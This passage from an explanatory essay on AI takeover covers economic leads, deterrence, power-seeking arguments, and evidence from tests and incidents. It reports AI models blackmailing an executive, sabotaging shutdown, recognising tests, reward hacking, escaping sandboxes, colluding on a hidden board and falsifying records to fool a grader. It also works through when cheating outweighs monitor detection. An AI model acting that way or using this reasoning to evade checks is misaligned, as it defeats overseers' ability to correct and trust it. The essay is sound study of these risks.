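Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three months to two years. Nobody knows the right values for most of the inputs, so each simulation drew them at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times richer after twenty years. A leader 100 times richer that spent a tenth of its income on computer hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. In the remaining runs, the leader stayed ahead but was on average only about 30 percent richer.

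The 50 percent figure depends heavily on the range chosen for p, so it isn't the probability of economic domination. Values of p were drawn from between −0.3 and 0.5, which meant that AI progress feeds on itself in about five-eighths of the runs. Roughly 78 percent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the others. The model shows that whether a lead lasts depends mostly on whether AI speeds up AI research faster than its discoveries leak out, but it can't be used to predict whether a lead will last.

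The model also shows why waiting is dangerous. Suppose other countries wait until the leader is five times richer, then cut it off from chips and other supplies as firmly as they can. This prevents the hundredfold gap only about 12 percent of the time if AI progress feeds on itself, compared with 93 percent if it doesn't.

Even a hundredfold gap isn't control of the world, and Sytsma says that economic dominance need not let a country coerce others. The model also assumes that the AI does what its owners want. An AI that took over by this route would first have to gain control of the leading country and then wait for the rest of the world to become too poor to resist. In the runs where AI progress feeds on itself, the hundredfold gap takes about ten years on average to appear, which is much slower than in the stories about Agent-5 and Sable and long enough for several elections.

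### Experiments, factories and electricity

A superintelligence could think of a new weapon in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test and build it. Intelligence alone doesn't make cells divide faster or concrete harden sooner. *Contra EY*, a blog post answering Yudkowsky, asks whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in Kraus's summary, that it would need far fewer trials than people do. It could learn more from existing data and simulations, build in large safety margins where it was unsure, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could speed up research a great deal, but doubts they would be enough to quickly produce something like self-copying microscopic factories, especially if the AI was only moderately superhuman.

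According to Sytsma, it now takes two and a half to six and a half years to build a chip factory and about one to five and a half years to build a data centre. Part of that time goes to paperwork, which a frightened or enthusiastic government can waive, as both superpowers do in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* also points out that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggests that a robot economy might double about once a year at first, compared with about every twenty years for today's economy.

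An AI would also depend on people for a long time. People run the power stations, mine the copper and repair the cooling systems, so an AI that killed them before it had robots to replace them would soon stop running. Suppose it needed 100 million robots to keep the mines, power stations and chip factories going. At a steady one million a month, building them would take more than eight years. If production started at that rate and doubled every year, it would take just under three.

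Three years is a long time for an AI to hide its plan, but the delay wouldn't prevent a takeover by itself. Slow factories and human-run power stations only determine how long the AI must behave well before it can act. They would rule out the fastest scenarios, in which an AI goes from a laboratory to world domination in a few days, unless it found a kind of manufacturing that people don't know about. In the slower scenarios, people build the factories for the AI because they want what it makes. They also become more dependent on it each year, so shutting it down would become more disruptive while it is still behaving perfectly.

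### Nuclear deterrence

A country that can answer any attack with nuclear weapons is hard to conquer. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in capability and also broke nuclear deterrence. If capability grew gradually, other countries could keep up. According to Pimpale, deterrence depends on leaders being able and willing to strike back, enough of their weapons surviving the first attack, and the reply hurting the attacker in some way the attacker cares about.

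Destroying all of an enemy's weapons at once is very hard, because even a nearly perfect attack can leave enough of them to retaliate. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an AI has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. Its chance of sinking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If its chance with each is 99 percent, its chance of sinking all ten rises to about 90 percent. That still leaves one chance in ten that at least one submarine survives, with enough missiles to destroy several cities. This calculation assumes that the ten searches are independent. A new sensor that could detect submarines anywhere in the ocean would find all ten together, and some strategists worry about that kind of breakthrough.

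Experts disagree about whether such breakthroughs are likely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country with superintelligence could disarm all the others cheaply. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who holds this view, imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he thinks rivals could defeat these schemes with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A country that sees a rival building interceptors can build decoys, which are usually cheaper. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires building the factories first, and rivals could see them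 by satellite.

Deterrence works less well against an AI than against a state because an AI has no cities or grandchildren to lose. It does have data centres to lose, but those are in countries full of people. If an AI in Virginia threatened Russia, Russia could retaliate only by attacking the United States, whose government might be as much the AI's victim as Russia.

Deterrence also can't stop an AI that people trust, because its takeover need not look like an attack. In *AI 2027*, the AI takes over without disarming any nuclear power by force, because both superpowers have let it run their defences. Rendall and colleagues worry that governments might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, to save time in a crisis, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A government that did this would be giving the AI the one weapon that could have deterred it. So deterrence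 can probably stop an open conquest, but only while people control the missiles.

### Rivals who strike first

Other countries could act before the AI was finished. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, writes that a country about to face a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive action, including war, because it could be too late to act afterwards. Katzke and Futerman think a country can race towards superintelligence without running this risk only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. They consider secrecy almost impossible because the project would be too big to hide.

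The third exception fits the present situation fairly well. When several developers are within a few months of one another, each has a reason to keep competing rather than bomb the leader. The incentive to attack would grow as the lead grew, but rivals might not be able to tell that the lead was growing, since companies keep their newest models private.

Countries have also been reluctant to start preventive wars. In the late 1940s the United States knew that the Soviet Union would soon have atomic bombs, and several senior officers wanted to attack first. Pimpale recalls that the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower rejected such a war, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." But sabotage is a smaller step than nuclear war, and Pimpale thinks today's AI projects are quite vulnerable to hackers and missiles.

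A successful attack on a data centre would delay its owner by a year or more, so an attacker that was three months behind would take the lead. That would matter a great deal to the two countries, but it might not change the risk of AI takeover, because the attacker's own AI would be on course to become the first superintelligence. Sabotage can stop a takeover only if it leads to a lasting agreement or both sides keep wrecking each other's projects indefinitely.

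Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that nobody is tempted to start a war over it. This could well make war less likely, but spare data centres and backup power supplies that protect an AI from foreign saboteurs would also make it harder for anybody else to shut down. The owners would need their own reliable off switch, and the AI must not be in charge of its security.

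### Defences that also use AI

Stories about takeover often give the attacker technology from the distant future and leave everyone else in the present. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this complaint about Kokotajlo's scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that biological attack, hacking and superhuman persuasion were all far from certain to succeed. The scenario's world has cured most diseases by 2029, and Buterin found it implausible that it wouldn't also have a wearable device that protected people from new infections as they encountered them. He made a similar point about hacking, since programmers already leave fewer bugs per thousand lines of code than they did in 1990.

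Vitalik Buterin is right that defenders would have AI too, but it matters whose side that AI is on. In a LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, one reader objected that in the AI 2027 scenario, all the best AIs have joined the same coalition and supply all the defensive technology. They could fail to invent a device that would hinder the takeover, or deliver a poor version of it. The reader doubted that having hundreds of AI companies would help much, because they would all train their systems on similar data with similar methods.

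The effect of that similarity is easy to underestimate. Suppose a city relies on six AI systems to detect new diseases, and each has a 10 percent chance of being secretly disloyal. If the systems are independent, the chance that all six are disloyal is one in a million. If all six are copies of one model, the chance is one in ten, because the five extra copies add no protection.

Some defences work even if nobody trusts the AI that designed them. An engineer can test an air filter by blowing dust through it. A small program can check a mathematical proof, as mathematicians did with Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A stockpile of masks and food doesn't need any software. Such defences can't protect a government from bad advice, but they would make sudden attacks like the one at the end of *AI 2027* much less likely to work. They have to be in place before an attack, and people have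 to do the testing themselves.

### Which obstacles could stop a takeover?

Another RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They found that it would be immensely difficult in each case but could not rule it out. The AI would have to have the goal of causing human extinction, gain control of important physical systems, keep people from noticing, and be able to keep running afterwards without human maintenance.

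Extinction is harder to achieve than control in one respect, because it requires killing everyone. An attack that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave more than 80 million people alive, but it might easily be enough for a takeover. An AI whose only goal was control might not need to kill anybody, though it would still have to avoid detection until it was strong enough. If it took power against people's will, it would also need to keep its machines running without their help or force them to help.

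Most of the physical obstacles only slow an AI down. Laboratories, factories and robots take time, and a patient AI could wait. The delay gives people a chance to find out what the AI is doing, but in *AI 2027* they find out and vote to carry on anyway. A foreign rival could also end the leading AI's lead by bombing it, but the next AI could still be dangerous.

Only people who can still overrule the AI, and are willing to, can stop a takeover. They might be able to shut down its data centres, control nuclear weapons that it can't access, or run another AI that doesn't share its goals. An AI would find it very hard to take all of these powers by force, at least in its first few years, unless it made a breakthrough that defenders could neither foresee nor copy. It could gain them much more easily if governments removed the main obstacles themselves, for example by giving it control of their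 power grids to save money and their missiles to save time. A lead in intelligence could therefore become control of the world, but probably over years and with a great deal of human help.

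## Would such an AI try to take control?

A government could put a superintelligent AI in charge of its power stations and missiles, and the AI might run them well. It would try to take over the world only if it wanted something that control would help it get. The main argument in AI safety starts from an AI with a dull, harmless goal. The AI doesn't have to hate people or want to be free, as machines in films usually do.

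### From a harmless goal to a grab for power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in detail in *The basic AI drives* (2008). One of his examples was a chess-playing robot with reasons to pursue two aims that nobody gave it. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games once it's off. It also has a reason to get more computers, including other people's, because they would let it look further ahead.

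Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected nearly all advanced systems to have them unless designers took care to prevent it. A system would also protect its goals from change, since a chess robot reprogrammed to prefer draughts would win fewer chess games. He allowed that some exceptional systems would want to alter their own goals.

In 2012 Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence wouldn't automatically be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, such as survival, resources, better technology and more intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently put the first thesis more simply when he told an audience in Toronto that being intelligent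 and wanting what we want are "two very different things" (quoted in Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

A takeover requires four more conditions. For example, an AI whose goal is to shorten a shipping company's delivery times would have to care about deliveries years from now as well as today's. Its goal would have to conflict with what people want, perhaps because it would still put speed first when they would rather have quiet streets. The AI would have to notice that people could stop it, and conclude that taking away their power would serve its goal better than working with them. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41 percent.

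Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, think the first two steps are very likely. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect a superintelligence to pursue goals, and to pursue the wrong ones. They point out that the leading companies are trying to build AI that can do anything a person can. Much of what people do, such as running a company or a research project, takes years of working towards a goal.

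### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner and four colleagues formalized part of this argument mathematically. A small maze shows how their proof works. An agent at a fork can go left to one room or right to three, and it must stay permanently in whichever room it enters. Each room has a different reward. There are 24 ways to distribute the four rewards among the rooms. The best reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18, so an agent that always makes the best choice goes right in three-quarters of the cases.

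With one room on the left and n rooms on the right, going right is better under n/(n + 1) of the possible reward schemes. If the room on the left stands for being switched off and there are 99 rooms on the right, staying on is better under 99 percent of the schemes.

Turner and his colleagues define an agent's power in a given position as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the rewards in the maze are random numbers between 0 and 1, the left path is worth 1/2 on average and the best of the three rooms on the right is worth 3/4, so the right path gives the agent more power. The theorems extend this to much larger environments with a similar symmetry, where the options on one side include a copy of those on the other.

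This result is real, but it falls far short of showing that an AI would take over. It counts all possible reward schemes equally, and developers don't choose one at random. Hardly any possible strings of characters are working computer programs, yet programmers write working programs every day. Likewise, AIs that accept being switched off may be rare among all possible AIs, but a company could still build one.

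The 2021 theorems also assume an agent that always makes the best possible choice. Turner and a colleague later extended them to many decision-makers that don't. But Turner has also argued that reward shapes a neural network during training, and that the network need not end up wanting reward. If so, we can learn little about what a trained AI wants by counting reward schemes.

The agent in the maze is also alone, so it can gain power by keeping its options open without taking anything from anyone. Thorstad, who doubts that AI will improve explosively, makes a related objection to the whole argument. Power might help an agent reach its goal without the agent seeking it. An agent might also seek some power without seeking enough to take control from humanity permanently, just as most people would find more money useful but never rob a bank.

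The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds an even earlier gap in Bostrom's argument. The argument assumes that power promotes almost any goal, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal is. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would otherwise have been, so a lot depends on what the act is compared with. An AI that has to add up a column of figures is more likely to succeed if it seizes a country's computers than if it does nothing, but hardly more likely than if it just does the sum. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor its main competitor, on which an act has to fit the goal, supports the frightening conclusion.

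These objections are strongest when an AI can nearly finish its job without extra power. If behaving well gives it a 99 percent chance of success, a takeover is worth trying only if it is even more likely to work. The objections are weaker for goals without a natural stopping point. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would always have more to make.

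### Could it have no long-range goals, or prefer a deal?

Today's language models first learn to predict text that people have written, and developers then train them to be helpful assistants. Predicting the next word doesn't require long-term plans. A model trained this way might answer every question very well and have no goals beyond its answer. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, starts with a fixed goal and works out everything else from it.

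This objection was stronger when AI mostly answered questions. Companies now also reward models for completing long tasks, because customers will pay for an agent that keeps going when it runs into difficulty. This trains models to work around obstacles, which can include people, even though it doesn't give them ambitions for the distant future.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He is answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect an AI's motives to turn out strange and therefore deadly. A taxi driver may have bizarre dreams about what to do with the world and still take every passenger to the airport. But the driver has never had the chance to act on those dreams, whereas one of the situations that matter for an AI is the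 first time it really could take over, and nobody can safely test that in advance.

An AI that did want power might also prefer a deal to a fight. Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that missile defences would work against a determined rival, is best known for explaining why wars are puzzling. A war destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a deal that both would prefer. If an AI has a probability p of winning, and fighting would cost it c and cost people h (all as shares of what is at stake), both sides do better with any deal that gives the AI a share between

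p − c and p + h

With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 on each side, any share from 50 to 70 percent would do.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied this reasoning to AI. In Fearon's account, wars happen when the two sides disagree about who would win, or when they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein worries that both problems could be severe with AI. People might badly misjudge what the AI could do. A company that promised its AI half of something could retrain it the following week to want nothing. The AI would also have trouble making a believable promise, because if its chance of winning rose from 60 to 95 percent over the next year, it would have a strong reason to renegotiate.

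Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have proposed giving AIs some legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose from a conflict. Contracts are worth something only while courts can enforce them, so this would help most with AIs that are not yet strong enough to ignore courts. An AI that had a 99 percent chance of winning and would lose almost nothing by fighting would refuse any deal that gave it less than about 99 percent of future wealth. If the future were very rich, the remaining one percent might still give humanity a good living, but people would depend on the AI to keep its word.

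### Rewarding the score instead of the help

Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, argues that current training methods could give AI a bad motive without anyone intending it. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they rate highly more common. He and Hinton gave talks in Toronto in November 2026. Field reports that both consider this method a temporary fix, because it gives models an incentive to score highly and does not teach them to help people.

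An AI that seeks high ratings and an AI that tries to do its task well will usually act the same way. A student who wants good marks and a student who wants to understand chemistry both revise for the exam, but they behave differently when somebody leaves the answers on a desk. A rater can catch a wrong answer about the capital of France, but if the rater can't tell whether ten thousand lines of code are secure, code that only looks secure will earn the same score as code that is.

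Programs maximized scores long before they could hold a conversation. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to win races, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race.

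Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, examines what happens when developers add a penalty for breaking safety rules but don't always notice when a model breaks them. A simple version of the calculation gives 1 point for completing a task. Let a be the model's chance of completing it by breaking a rule, b its chance if it obeys, q the chance that a monitor catches the violation, and F the fine. Breaking the rule earns more on average whenever

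a − b > qF

On a task that is impossible within the rules, b is zero. Suppose cheating works half the time, the penalty is 4 points and the monitor catches one violation in ten. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.5 points and the expected penalty is 0.4, so cheating raises the model's expected score. If the monitor catches two in ten, the expected penalty rises to 0.8 and cheating lowers the expected score. But training also rewards a model for avoiding the monitor, and if the model learned to halve its chance of getting caught, cheating would raise its expected score again. Baum concludes that more training can make a model less safe. A model may also learn to follow the rules only in exercises that look like safety training.

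An AI that wanted only a high score on its current task might cheat to get it and then want nothing more. The danger is greater if the AI cares about its scores in general, because people can lower them, change how they are calculated, or switch the AI off. It could protect its scores permanently only by controlling the people who award them.

Developers can repair the faults they find and build better graders. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects this to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. That would mean relying on the AIs before anyone knew how to make them reliable, much as Good relied on his machine to explain how to control it.

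### Blackmail and shutdown in staged tests

Researchers can test for motives by putting a model in a made-up situation where bad behaviour would help it. In June 2025 Anthropic published one such experiment with 16 models from several companies. Each model handled email for a fictional firm, and the messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

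The experimenters had left the models few good alternatives to blackmail and put the compromising email where they could hardly miss it. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might also recognize the plot and continue the story as expected. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. But they do show that training had not ruled out blackmail, which a model can carry out even if it is only playing a role.

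In the same year, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. The models worked through simple maths problems and were warned partway through that the computer was about to switch off. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

Those results resemble the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot, but the models may simply have put the instruction to finish the problems ahead of the instruction to let the machine switch off. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with an added statement that the shutdown took priority over the unfinished problems, the resistance disappeared. This is encouraging evidence of obedience, but it also means that a model may disable its own off switch because someone worded an instruction carelessly.

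The newest models do much better on some tests of this kind. In November 2026 the security news site Help Net Security reported Anthropic's results from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, that testers had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

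Some of this improvement may come from models recognizing tests. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

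Considering the possibility of being in a test isn't the same as believing it, and in Anthropic's blackmail experiment the difference in behaviour was large. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it said it was in a test. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes another of the Toronto lectures, in which Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

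Models also misbehave in ways that no tester planned. Christiano told his audience about a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had given a difficult challenge. By Field's account, the agent published malicious code on a public website to help it complete the challenge, and a volunteer who maintained the software stood in its way. The agent invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable, and it broke into the volunteer's email. It seems to have done this only to succeed at the challenge.

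### The Hugging Face breach

The largest known incident of this kind began in July 2026, during a routine OpenAI test of how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and was running them in sandboxes that were supposed to have no connection to the internet or to one another. The agents found ways to connect to both the internet and one another, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An article in Fortune (2026) described the incident as sounding more like science fiction than a technical report.

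OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorized shared message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Nearly all were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

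Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a surprisingly small goal. They hoped to learn how a test's automated grader worked so that they could fool it. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with such tasks soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in was unnecessary.

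Some of what happened matches Omohundro's predictions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI sort the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 66 as seeking credentials or shared computing resources more broadly. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek such things because they are useful for almost any goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely.

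Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Omohundro's robot protects itself so that it can reach its own goal, but many of these agents risked their own tasks to help the others. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances, and several crashed or ended their own runs. One agent received a message urging it to go ahead because it had no score left to lose.

This willingness to help matters to the question of takeover because copies that didn't share goals might report one another. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. Many agents knew that the attack was outside their instructions. One refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a real person because the email would have been deceptive. But more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board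 during the attack joined in. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents made little effort to hide from people. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent falsified the record of its own actions, but these were small trials meant to fool the automated grader. The agents were also badly organized at times. They interfered with each other's work, ignored requests to pause, and once gave colleagues only about 40 seconds to object to a risky step.

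Even so, OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what that meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20, nine days after the main break-in. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, and says the safeguards on its public products would have detected them.

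### What today's models can reveal about a superintelligence

The breach weakens one of the objections to the argument that such an AI would have a motive to take control. A model that begins by imitating human text can end up pursuing a goal for days, gathering resources and working around the people who set the rules, even when the goal is only to pass an exam, as it was for these agents. If a superintelligence had the same habits, people could get in its way simply by giving it a task it couldn't complete within the rules.

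The breach shows that the agents would break through security to do well on a test, but not that they wanted lasting control of anything. As far as the records show, they had no plans for Hugging Face beyond the test, and many lost interest in a resource once it seemed useless to them. The investigators agreed with OpenAI to leave some questions out, including whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

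More intelligence could make an AI behave better or worse. A smarter agent might have realized that the grader made no check, and so left Hugging Face alone. It would also better understand what its developers wanted, although the July agents mostly understood that and went ahead anyway. If it decided to cheat, it would probably leave fewer messages behind.

Good test results are harder to interpret than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model is secretly waiting for an opportunity to seize power, and that a harmless model passes a certain safety test 99 percent of the time. If a waiting model would fail half the time, a pass lowers the 10 percent chance to about 5 percent. But if a waiting model can recognize the test and passes as often as a harmless one, the chance stays at 10 percent after a pass, and even after a thousand more tests of the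 same kind.

Today's models are probably not waiting in this way, or are not good at it. The agents in July wrote their plans in records that their developers could read, and an AI waiting for its chance to take over would be unlikely to have drawn so much attention to itself over an exam. Researchers can therefore still catch bad motives and try to train them out, as Anthropic may have done between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. They will know less about the first superintelligence's motives, because the only conclusive test would be to give it a real chance to take over.

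## What if several AIs, or the people who own one, take control instead?

The first superintelligent AI might seek control but never get it. Other AIs could stop it, many AIs could share control, or its owners could use it to take power for themselves. If several AIs or groups hold power and none dominates, researchers call this a multipolar outcome, the opposite of Bostrom's singleton. Some writers on AI call these two futures "polytheism" and "monotheism".

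Under monotheism, one AI controls everything, so its makers have a single chance to give it the right goals. Under polytheism, many AIs of roughly equal power coexist for a long time. A company that came six months late would lose customers, but not its chance to influence the future. If the first AI turned out badly, people could learn from it while they built the second and third, as developers did after some early chatbots insulted their users. But they would have to keep getting it right, because each new AI could go wrong.

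There may be no clear first superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI progress might keep accelerating after AI reaches the human level, in which case there would be no single great step. If companies released a better model every few weeks, historians might disagree about which was the first superintelligence, and a later one, perhaps the thirtieth, might take control.

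### A world of AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people could have superintelligence without building anything like a mind with plans. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from what AI companies were selling at the time, such as translation and image recognition, which he calls services. According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation system might draw on more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any human translator has, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the document and would then stop.

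AI research also consists of tasks, so AI services could take it over one task at a time. One service might propose designs and another might test them. Eventually there would be services for nearly everything, including making new services. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services". It could produce an intelligence explosion while people still decide what to ask for. If the singularity is defined as a takeover by the first superintelligent AI, it would never happen in such a world, though Good would probably think his prediction of an intelligence explosion had come true.

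Drexler also argues that a dangerous AI agent would arrive too late to take over a world that had prepared for it. Bostrom's "superpowers" depend on how capable everyone else is. An AI that could break into every computer of 2019 would have no hacking superpower if equally good AIs had already secured those computers. Drexler suggests having some AIs invent attacks while others design defences, in simulations that favour the attackers. The defences would then be built well before anyone needs them.

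This plan requires the services to come first, which has only partly happened. Drexler thought agents with broad goals would offer customers little that services could not. Companies have since found that many customers want to hand over a whole project, and one general model can now translate documents, write code and manage the work. Drexler also conceded that fast progress with private tools could open wide gaps between competing groups, which is how a takeover by the first superintelligent AI would begin.

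Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers with ties to Google, write in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the vision of the singularity as a single mind is "almost certainly wrong" in its most basic assumption. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from groups. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system as a whole did more than he could. They also found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 solve hard problems partly by generating arguments between different points of view in their working notes.

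Evans and colleagues want AIs to check one another through institutions. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software, and a court's AI might review the risk assessments of a government's AI. The proposal is sensible, but the history of institutions gives little reason to expect power to stay divided. Evans and colleagues mention corporations and states as groups that act with a collective agency no member fully controls, and states made up of millions of quarrelling people have often conquered their neighbours. A superintelligence made up of many AIs might likewise take over by acting together.

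### Many AIs that displace people

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells a two-part story of a takeover by AIs in general. Christiano thinks the failure would probably not come from a single malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

In the first part of Christiano's scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI gets very good at improving whatever people can measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime, and persuading voters is easier than helping them work out what they believe. If a police force rewarded its AI for fewer complaints, the AI might suppress complaints and hide the force's failures. Investors would still own companies on paper, but their AI advisers would manipulate them into thinking their decisions had made a difference. People would get richer for a while and argue about whether anything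 was wrong.

The second part is the "bang". Training keeps whatever scores well, and an AI that seeks influence has reason to score well because good scores lead to wider use. If people then give more responsibility to the AIs that seem nicest, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Eventually people depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if many failed at once. A war or a cyberattack sets off the first failures, and each one makes others more likely. AIs that had behaved well now have more to gain by securing a place in whatever comes next than by cooperating, even if they never plotted together.

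Control could also change hands quietly. In one version, military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out. A commenter on *What failure looks like* complained that its mild wording misled readers, including a Vox journalist, into thinking the story contained no robot armies. If armies are automated by then, AIs that turn against people will control them.

This would be an AI takeover, but not by the first AI, and power would end up with many systems that might have quite different goals. It would also be hard to date. Christiano doubts that there would be any one point at which people agreed that things had gone wrong. He disagrees with the first-AI theorists mainly about speed. If takeoff were fast enough, he writes, events would look more like the usual picture of an AI takeover, and the same problems would occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

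### Losing influence without a seizure of power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which nobody seizes control. They argue that societies serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that didn't need people in these roles.

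AI could remove that need. Thousands of people grow, ship and brew coffee because shoppers pay for it, and shoppers have money mainly because somebody pays for their work. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would no longer give people a say in what the economy produces. Firms that kept humans in charge out of loyalty would lose business to firms that didn't. Governments might also become less responsive to their citizens. States that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily than states that live on taxes from their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same.

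Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment would be relative if people's income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold. They would live better than today, but their share of all income would fall to about 2 percent, and they would have little say in how the other 98 percent was used. Disempowerment would become absolute if AI-run businesses then outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford food or heating.

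The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and share out the money, but citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed them. They might still be able to protect themselves through elections, but they would have lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

In a gradual loss of control, it is hard to say who would be in control at the end. Each AI might be doing exactly what its owner asked, and none would have sought power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk from many agents, rather than from one agent causing one defining event. People worldwide would lose control, perhaps permanently, but no single AI would gain it. The scenario therefore fails several conditions of the first-AI definition.

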